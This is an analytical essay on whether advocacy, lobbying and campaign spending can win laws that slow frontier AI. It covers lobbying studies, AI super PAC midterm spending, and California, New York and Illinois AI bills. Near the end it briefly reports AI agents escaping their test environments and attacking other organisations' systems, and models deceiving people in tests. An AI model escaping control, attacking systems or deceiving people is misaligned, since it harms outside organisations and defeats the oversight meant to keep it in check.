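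The calls in Michigan probably did not change the outcome. The House passed the bill by 70 votes, so the winning side would still have had a large majority after losing 12 per cent of the chamber. In New Mexico, the House passed the special session's tax rebate by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart (2008), a non-profit that records legislators' votes. Eighteen supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. These experiments show that legislators' votes can change, but not that a campaign can pass a bill that would otherwise fail.

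The calculation also assumes that every legislator is open to persuasion. On a divisive bill, most members will have decided before anyone phones them. Suppose 35 of the 100 are firmly in favour, 45 are firmly against, and the other 20 would split evenly. The bill would get 45 votes, as in the second row of the table. But if only those 20 can change their minds, a 12-point effect adds between two and three votes instead of 12, and the bill still fails. To pass it, the campaign would have to make each of the 20 at least 30 points more likely to vote yes.

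### What officials think about AI

Officials may be easier to persuade about AI than about older issues, because many of them feel poorly informed about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. About 57 per cent were Republicans and 36 per cent Democrats. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades. They also said they knew too little to make decisions about AI and did not expect to make any in the next few years.

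Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, who went from minority to majority support. ChatGPT came out roughly midway between the surveys, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from those of other events. Still, the change suggests that officials' views were not yet fixed, and that a visible advance in AI might shift them more than any campaign could.

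The parties differed less over what AI would do than over what government should do about it. An advocate who convinces a Republican official that AI is dangerous may still be far from winning support for a new rule. The specific policies that Hatz and colleagues discuss mostly concern uses of AI, such as hiring, court decisions and replacing workers, rather than how powerful a model anyone may train.

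Local officials also have little say over research beyond planning decisions on data centres. Tech Policy Press' *AI reached local governments before policy did* describes a survey of small local governments, which mainly wanted staff training and help with rules for their own use of AI. State legislators have more relevant powers, but researchers know less about their views on AI. Jacobson and colleagues received survey responses from 129 of them in 44 states, fewer than 2 per cent of the country's roughly 7,400. Those who responded were probably more interested in AI policy than their colleagues.

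*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports an experiment on how to get state legislators interested in AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they sent randomly assigned emails to legislators across the country. Emails that told a story about AI and emails with expert information got about equal engagement, and both got more than a plain message. The result is useful for getting emails opened, but clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than signing a public statement, let alone voting to restrict an industry.

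### When rich companies oppose the bill

Bergan expects calls from voters to have less effect on issues that are well publicised and divide the parties. Few people were following the Michigan bill in the news, and neither party had a clear position on it. The other bills had some opponents. Business groups, for example, opposed one of the veterans' bills because it encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off. But none of the experiments involved a bill that could have cost a few companies billions.

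The experiments also measured the effect of one side's efforts when the other side did little to respond. If the AI companies saw that phone calls were winning votes for a training cap, they could arrange calls from voters who work in the industry or fear losing to China. Two campaigns of equal strength would roughly cancel out. The companies could also give legislators reasons to doubt the bill. Zelizer's critical briefing suggests that this can work, especially if the doubts reach legislators through someone they trust.

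The null results are an equally poor guide to such a fight. Three friendly lobbyists failed to win much public support from legislators for college funding and help for veterans, but they had little to offer except information. An AI company can also offer jobs in a member's district or threaten to fund her opponent, neither of which these experiments tested. The results therefore weaken the claim that lobbyists get their way by supplying expertise, but they are little evidence about whether lobbyists get their way with money.

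Studies of more divisive issues have to work without random assignment. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on Congress, finds that lobbying has a modest effect on votes about the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. It uses campaign contributions as a proxy for contact with lobbyists, so its estimate depends on how well the two match. It also leaves out bills that never reached a vote. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, point out that few studies have linked lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each bill.

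The positive results probably apply best to minor AI bills in state legislatures. A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, might get little news coverage and have no clear party line, so 20 or 30 calls to each undecided legislator could well be worthwhile. A cap on training runs would attract national attention, organised opposition and pressure from party leaders. Calls might still help, but expecting a 12-point effect would be very optimistic.

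Advocates could find out more by running their own experiment. A group with time to brief 100 legislators could list 200, randomly choose 100 to brief, and compare how many in each half cosponsor its bill. If 10 per cent would cosponsor without a briefing, the experiment would detect an increase to 22 per cent more often than not. It would usually miss an increase to 15 per cent, so the group would need to repeat the experiment in several states before concluding that its briefings did not work.

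## Lobbying and campaign money

No company would let a researcher randomly choose which politicians it supports, so evidence on what a rich industry can achieve by spending heavily comes from records of what organisations spent and what happened afterwards. If the pessimists are right, the richer side should usually win.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues that lobbyists worked on between 1999 and 2002. Earlier research had often looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, and so missed the many proposals that nobody takes up. To avoid this, Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations at random from the lobbying reports that federal law requires, giving the most active the best chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or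 she had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes.

For each issue, the researchers identified the competing sides, added up each side's resources, and followed events for about four years to see who got what they wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying expenditure | 64 | 52% |
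| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Recent officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Allies among committee leaders and senior department officials | 55 | 56% |
| Allies among party leaders or in the White House | 31 | 45% |

The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time. With only 64 issues, luck could easily shift the result by ten percentage points, so the true rate might be 60 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be 80 per cent.

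One reason is that rich groups often campaign alongside poor ones. When phone companies campaigned to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to join it. Another is that a strong campaign tends to bring out strong opponents. Money also can't guarantee that a bill gets a vote. The phone tax bill had no organised opposition and passed the House with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill died in committee.

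### The advantage of wanting no change

Defending existing policy was much easier than changing it. On nearly seven issues in ten nothing changed within two years, and on about six in ten nothing changed within four. *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, by the blogger cainhillier, reports similar figures from the political scientist Christine Mahoney. In her American cases, 81 per cent of advocates defending existing policy reported some success, compared with 41 per cent of those seeking change. Lobbyists fully achieved their aims on 60 per cent of niche issues but only 7 per cent of system-wide ones. A cap on AI training would be a broad change to existing policy.

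Money looked more useful when Baumgartner and colleagues analysed defenders and challengers separately and compared each side's resources with its opponents'. They estimated that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years from 76 to 94 per cent, and challengers' chance of winning at least a modest change from 17 to 32 per cent.

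AI developers are defending the status quo, in which there is no cap. If these estimates applied to them, a large advantage in resources would cut their risk of losing within two years from 24 per cent to 6 per cent. The pessimists could fairly cite this result, though the effect was weaker after four years.

The president had a larger effect than money. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. That estimate rests on only 12 issues, but it suggests that a president who wanted a cap could outweigh a great deal of company spending.

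Money may matter more than the coin-toss figures suggest. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources, so the study offers little evidence about lopsided fights, and a fight over a training cap might be one. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying. And money can make an ally less active without changing his vote. One lobbyist told the researchers about a politician who voted the lobbyist's way but "did not twist arms" for the cause, because he hoped to raise money from business, especially technology companies. His voting record would not show that the cause had lost an active advocate.

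Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile these findings with Gilens' evidence that interest groups have influence. It argues that the total spending of opposing sides cancels out, but that a few long-established groups still tend to get their way. Baumgartner and colleagues had tested a similar idea using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying groups. Having more of those groups on a side did not predict success, partly because they opposed one another on 17 issues.

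The study also predates super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, so it can't show what happens when a super PAC spends millions against a single legislator.

### Meetings and lobbying budgets

European registers show how unequal access to officials can be. In the count mentioned earlier, from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), industry had 84 of senior European Commission officials' 97 meetings on AI, or 87 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave a lower figure for 2023, 78 per cent, perhaps because the first count stopped before the end of the year. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society groups. The technology sector's declared lobbying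 budgets in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, but these figures cover all its lobbying, not just AI.

Meetings peaked in March 2023, when the two members leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act proposed to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament later chose lighter requirements for most general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, attributes the change to lobbying. But some members had openly opposed the proposal, and the French government later resisted strict rules because it hoped to build up Mistral, a French developer. Companies may have gained much from politicians who already agreed with them.

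Microsoft asked European governments to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market, a request that bears directly on a slowdown. The final Act's exemption for research and testing, described earlier, suited Microsoft, but the meeting counts can't show whether Microsoft caused it.

American lobbying reports give an incomplete picture too. Under the rules that Baumgartner and colleagues describe, organisations must declare what they spend on contacting federal officials, but not what they spend on getting citizens to do so. The federal reports also do not cover lobbying of state governments.

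### OpenAI's plan for the states

In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a plan he calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass similar AI safety laws that the industry could accept, until together they amounted to a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that California and New York had already passed laws close to what the company wanted, after substantial input from its lobbyists, and that Illinois was next.

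The laws in California and New York require transparency and incident reports but add little new liability. Lehane modeled his approach on data privacy, where lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as too favorable to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

Lehane thought the large Democratic states would regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, and that only "what kind" of regulation was still undecided. This supports the optimists' claim that companies can't always block a law. But it also shows how a company that fails to prevent regulation can still get requirements it finds acceptable. OpenAI could comply with both laws without delaying its next model.

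Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, said the company had worked to weaken the California and New York laws. Lehane said OpenAI had particular success working through the governors, who worried that strict rules might cost their states business. A spokesperson for California's governor denied that any one group had outsized influence. But Calvin was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill, which added mandatory outside audits. Audits would delay new models only if developers had to wait for the results before training or releasing them.

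OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC that wants Congress to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Such an override could produce one set of rules for the whole country. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman acts in a personal capacity. In September, OpenAI expanded its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*).

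### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Brockman's super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. It borrowed its methods from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and the two share a spokesman, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Its leaders promised to oppose "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

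Estimates of Leading the Future's resources vary. By April 2026, the super PAC said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the super PAC's own total at over $75 million in June. The larger figure may include pledges or money held by affiliates. Official filings also don't always show where the money ended up. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

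The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has industry money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a related non-profit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Restricted gifts can still help an election campaign indirectly if they free other donors' money for it.

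Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy. Like the firm in the earlier worked example, it may also expect to gain from strict rules because it could meet them more easily than its rivals. The companies have already split over regulation, contrary to the pessimists' assumption that they would stay united. They have not yet split over a slowdown, because the two networks are arguing over safeguards and preemption, and a victory for Public First would not by itself delay any model.

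### The Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had made him its first target. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Most of the AI money in this race supported Bores, the losing candidate, who had regulated the industry. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Those sums add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, perhaps because they include later spending. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending, if it had any effect, helped replace one supporter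 of regulation with another.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Calvin, an opponent of Leading the Future, as noting that the group did not celebrate the result. He took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible, but it may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as to avoid more bad publicity. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his race for the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a transparency bill.

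### The November results

Published totals for midterm spending differ mainly because some include cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines about $170 million from crypto groups with $79 million from AI super PACs, spread over 68 House and Senate seats.

The morning after the election, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio. AI super PACs spent only about $7 million in the nine lost races.

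| Competitive race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1m for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Michigan Senate | $1.0m for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat won |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat won |
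| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Democrat won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican; $977,000 for the Democrat in the primary | Democrat won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican beat an independent |

The Alabama, Nebraska and general-election Colorado money came from Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Its candidate in Alabama lost too. A Democrat won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate, whichever side the AI money supported. Democrats took both houses of Congress that night, so most of these Republicans might have lost regardless of the AI money.

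Anger about AI may have contributed to the Democratic victory. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races. The winner in South Carolina had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The published tallies don't show whether AI money helped or hurt, because they don't compare the candidates it supported with similar candidates of the same party who received none. There were also too few competitive races for such a comparison to give a precise answer.

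Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Fairshake's side said the group had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

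### Safe seats and threats

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White found that nearly three-quarters of the AI and crypto industries' combined money had gone to competitive races, but that figure includes crypto's spending in Ohio.

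Some observers told Sledge that the AI groups had pulled back after noticing how much the public disliked the industry. Another explanation is that spending on safe seats made sense. A donation there can't change the result, but the winner may remember it for years. In the experiment on congressional offices described earlier, just calling visitors "donors" made an office more likely to offer a meeting with senior staff.

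The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that praised Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas primary, as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment. A branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won the nomination. His victory is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, but the spending may still affect how he votes.

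Election results also miss any influence that comes from fear. In Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a political operative sums up the crypto lobby's message to even mild critics as a promise to "end your career". A legislator who believes such a threat will quietly drop a bill without the super PAC having to spend anything.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough for two more efforts on the scale of the one against Bores. Suppose fifty members of Congress would each like to sponsor a cap on training. If only one does, the group could spend all of that money against her. If all fifty do, it can afford to attack only two of them, so each faces a 4 per cent risk. But each might wait for the others to go first, in which case enough money for two campaigns would have deterred all fifty.

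The midterms probably made such threats less frightening, since the candidate the crypto industry spent the most to defeat won in Ohio, and the candidate the AI industry spent the most to support in the general election lost in South Carolina. But a legislator in a safe seat still has to worry about a primary, where few people vote and the opponent belongs to the same party. Two days before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predicted that AI companies would face more hostility in Washington afterwards. That hostility could make legislators even less afraid of the companies, or persuade the companies to spend more.

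### Judging influence seat by seat

The blogger cainhillier argues that comparing the two networks' total spending misses how lobbying works. Political scientists have found that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained this in 2006 by describing lobbying as a subsidy, in which the lobbyist supplies research and draft text that a sympathetic office lacks the staff to produce. On this view, money matters most when it reaches an ally who can use it, so observers should track influence seat by seat.

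Baumgartner and colleagues' results give this some support. Having committee leaders and senior department officials as allies was one of the few advantages that predicted success, although the link was weak. The crypto industry spent only $1.9 million trying to save Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, but he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Because of that position, losing him may have hurt the industry more than several victories in safe seats helped it.

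Someone who wants frontier AI slowed would find it useful to know which members sit on the committees that would handle a training cap, whose draft text they rely on, and whether they would fight for the bill or merely vote for it. Spending records contain none of this information. A company could weaken a cap by giving one committee member a new definition of "training run", which could cost less than defeating the cap's sponsor in an election.

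## Frontier AI bills: what passed and what was cut

Legislatures publish each version of a bill along with the votes, so anyone can see what changed and when, whereas spending records rarely show how a clause was added or removed. The fullest legislative records on frontier AI come from three state bills: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; California's SB 53, which he signed in 2025; and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Legislators passed all three comfortably, but the AI industry had much more success with the governors.

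### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some of its duties applied before training began, including a requirement that developers be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would also have made companies legally liable for harm their models caused, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The rest of this comparison comes from the official analysis of the later bill, California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

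| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down | No separate requirement |
| Before release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a transparency report |
| Outside checks | Third-party audits | None |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the state's emergency services office |
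| Penalties | Liability for harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 could have delayed some frontier models. A developer without an adequate safety plan would have had to finish one before it started training. This would probably have taken a large company little extra time, because it could write the plan while it was installing chips. The ban on dangerous releases could have caused a much longer delay if tests had found a serious risk that the company didn't know how to fix. But no official would have had to approve a model in advance. The company would have first decided for itself whether a release was too dangerous, knowing that a court might later disagree.

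Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024, after Anthropic asked for changes, the Assembly's fiscal committee removed a proposed agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the weaker version by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Overriding a veto by Newsom would have taken 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill received.

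In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the "most expensive and large-scale models". He thought this might make people feel safer than they were, because smaller models could prove just as dangerous. He also thought "stringent" rules could burden California's leading companies in a global race, according to Michigan Public.

Governor Newsom's objection about size probably did not decide his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also targets the largest developers. Its main duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The two bills differed more in how much they required of those companies.

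### The bill Newsom signed

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Nobody voted against it in the Senate's committees, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after Newsom's expert group published its final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate's vote in May is therefore not evidence that senators supported those rules.

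In September the Assembly passed the complete bill by 45 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 Assembly members in favour, probably because members can add their names after the count if this doesn't change the result. With 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, both chambers had enough to override a veto.

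The official analysis lists 48 supporters, including the state's labour federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and eight opponents, all of them business or trade associations. No frontier developer appears on either list, though a company can oppose a popular bill through its trade association. Anthropic did endorse the bill shortly before the final votes.

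One such association, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill defined catastrophic risk too vaguely and could drive AI development out of California. The bill's sponsors replied to such concerns by writing that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a good argument for passing the bill, but in making it the sponsors also conceded that the bill would not slow any company down.

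Legislators also cut a provision from SB 53 that, as Wiener's office described it, let the attorney general change which companies the bill covered as technology advanced. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another law to make them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, California can't quickly extend its rules to those developers.

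Newsom's office presented SB 53 as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days (or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat), and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

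The law could delay a frontier model indirectly, by penalising a large developer that breaks its own published framework. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If a developer puts such a promise in its framework, California can fine it for breaking it. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, and the maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main rules cover, and far less for the leading ones.

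### How New York's bill became California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. Bores's campaign for Congress later attracted millions of dollars from both AI super PAC networks. The June version required companies to write safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It also forbade large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban, like a similar clause in SB 1047, could have delayed a release.

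MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that a New York governor can wait until late in the year to request a bill the legislature has passed. Hochul often uses the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass after she signs the original bill. She has used them more than any previous governor.

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to sources cited by Axios in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). SB 53 does not ban the deployment of dangerous models. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

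Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors negotiated several measures that went further than California's law back into the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version's added requirements on incident response and ownership disclosure. But the maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million.

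Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval memo, she listed what legislators had agreed to, including a new state office to receive the companies' reports, and wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Senate then passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed it in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

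New York's amended RAISE Act is unlikely to delay any frontier model. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that this could make it easier for companies to comply with both. A developer that already publishes a safety plan in California may need to do little more in New York than file extra paperwork.

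### Where opponents had most effect

Wiener, Gounardes and Bores already wanted to regulate the largest developers. Most of their colleagues voted with them, including for clauses that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Opponents did best at the final stage, where they had to persuade only the governor. Governors also have particular reason to worry about losing a large industry, because voters tend to blame them for the state of the economy.

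New York's procedure also helped opponents. Six months passed between the vote and the signature, and the negotiations over the text were private. This fits Culpepper's theory that companies do best when few voters are watching. A legislator could truthfully tell voters in June that she had voted to stop dangerous releases, even though the final law would not do so.

The governor's power can also change a bill before anyone votes on it. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener left out its audits, liability and ban on dangerous releases, and built SB 53 around recommendations from a group Newsom had chosen. Someone who looked only at the votes on SB 53 would conclude that the industry lost, although it had already avoided most of what it disliked in SB 1047.

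Governors can change their minds, however, and legislators have some power over them. Hochul first offered little more than California's law, then accepted several additions. She probably preferred a deal to a public veto of a bill that almost no senator had opposed. But legislators may find it easier to support a strict bill if they expect the governor to weaken it, so the large majorities might have shrunk if their votes had been final.

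### How typical these states are

California and New York are unusually favourable places for AI bills. Denford and colleagues studied 385 bills, with at least one from every state. They describe the period both as January 2023 to October 2025 and as the 2025 legislative session, so the total is a poor guide to how fast activity is growing. They looked for combinations of characteristics that the most active states shared, rather than estimating the effect of each characteristic separately.

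They found two combinations: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states had both: California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. The first three have passed similar frontier AI laws, Illinois in 2026. Republican-leaning states introduced far fewer bills, so advocates there are unlikely to get the reception that Wiener and Bores got.

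The study counts all bills introduced, whether or not they became law, and does not measure how strict they were. It therefore treats a Democratic governor as an advantage, although Democratic governors vetoed SB 1047 and weakened the RAISE Act. Many of the bills also covered subjects unrelated to frontier research, such as deepfakes, chatbots and the protection of individuals.

Denford and colleagues think some states lack the money to regulate AI and others lack the will. Money should be less of an obstacle to disclosure laws than to licensing. California's justice department expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year for eight staff, which even a poor state could probably afford. A licensing system would need people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and they can earn very high salaries at the companies they would inspect.

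A state's ability to slow frontier AI research depends mostly on whether the companies doing the research are there. Newsom's office counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California. A strict law there could affect more frontier research than disclosure laws in the other 49 states, but the governor alone could block it.

### The state laws of 2026

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which its supporters had modelled on the laws in California and New York (Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill had passed with broad support, and it also requires an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger (2026), *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audit could embarrass a careless company, but it does not force any developer to wait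 before training a model.

In September Newsom signed a law under which California will certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. He also issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) that month, which asked officials how the state could base auditors inside developers' laboratories, make companies report more cases of AI escaping control, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch requirement.

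His reversal followed a series of accidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributes the reversal to growing public alarm and notes that the governor is likely to run for president in 2028.

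This is good evidence that a powerful official can be persuaded, but weak evidence that meetings with advocates persuaded him. It fits better with the CAIP director's view that advocates should have legislation ready for a crisis. When Newsom wanted stronger rules quickly, he could take several from a bill that Wiener and his allies had drafted in 2024.

Even so, the executive order contained nothing that would slow research. A kill switch lets a company turn off a model it has already built, and embedded auditors could delay a model only if they could withhold approval. The new certification system will also take time to begin, since Newsom gave officials until May 2027 to publish the application procedure for auditing organisations.

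### A Californian limit on computing power

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill aimed directly at slowing research. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as intended "to slow down advancements". Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two of the groups behind SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

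Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill that would require large developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems. The state's emergency services office, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would have the power to set the pace of development.

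The cap would delay frontier models if it were below what developers wanted to use. Unlike a halt on new data centres, the monthly reports would reveal whether a company had switched chips from serving customers to training. They would do less about more efficient training methods, and a company might move its research to another state. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package of bills legislators announced that day also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

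The bill's prospects depend heavily on Xavier Becerra, who was elected governor in November. Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" (Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). All four measures could become law without limiting how much computing power a developer may use. Becerra may also support a cap on computing power, but his enthusiasm for regulation does not guarantee it.

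### The Sanders-Casar ban and Anthropic's draft

The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cause a more certain delay, because it would pause development above its computing threshold as soon as it took effect and later make developers wait for federal approval. Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence to include any system that people could "easily" modify to reach the banned level, so a company could not avoid the ban simply by training a model to hide or refuse to use its most dangerous skills.

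Roll Call reports that the bill's "precursor" traits include a system's ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Some existing models have deceived people in tests, which supports Reason's objection that the bill could outlaw current products. The penalties are also far heavier than California's. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

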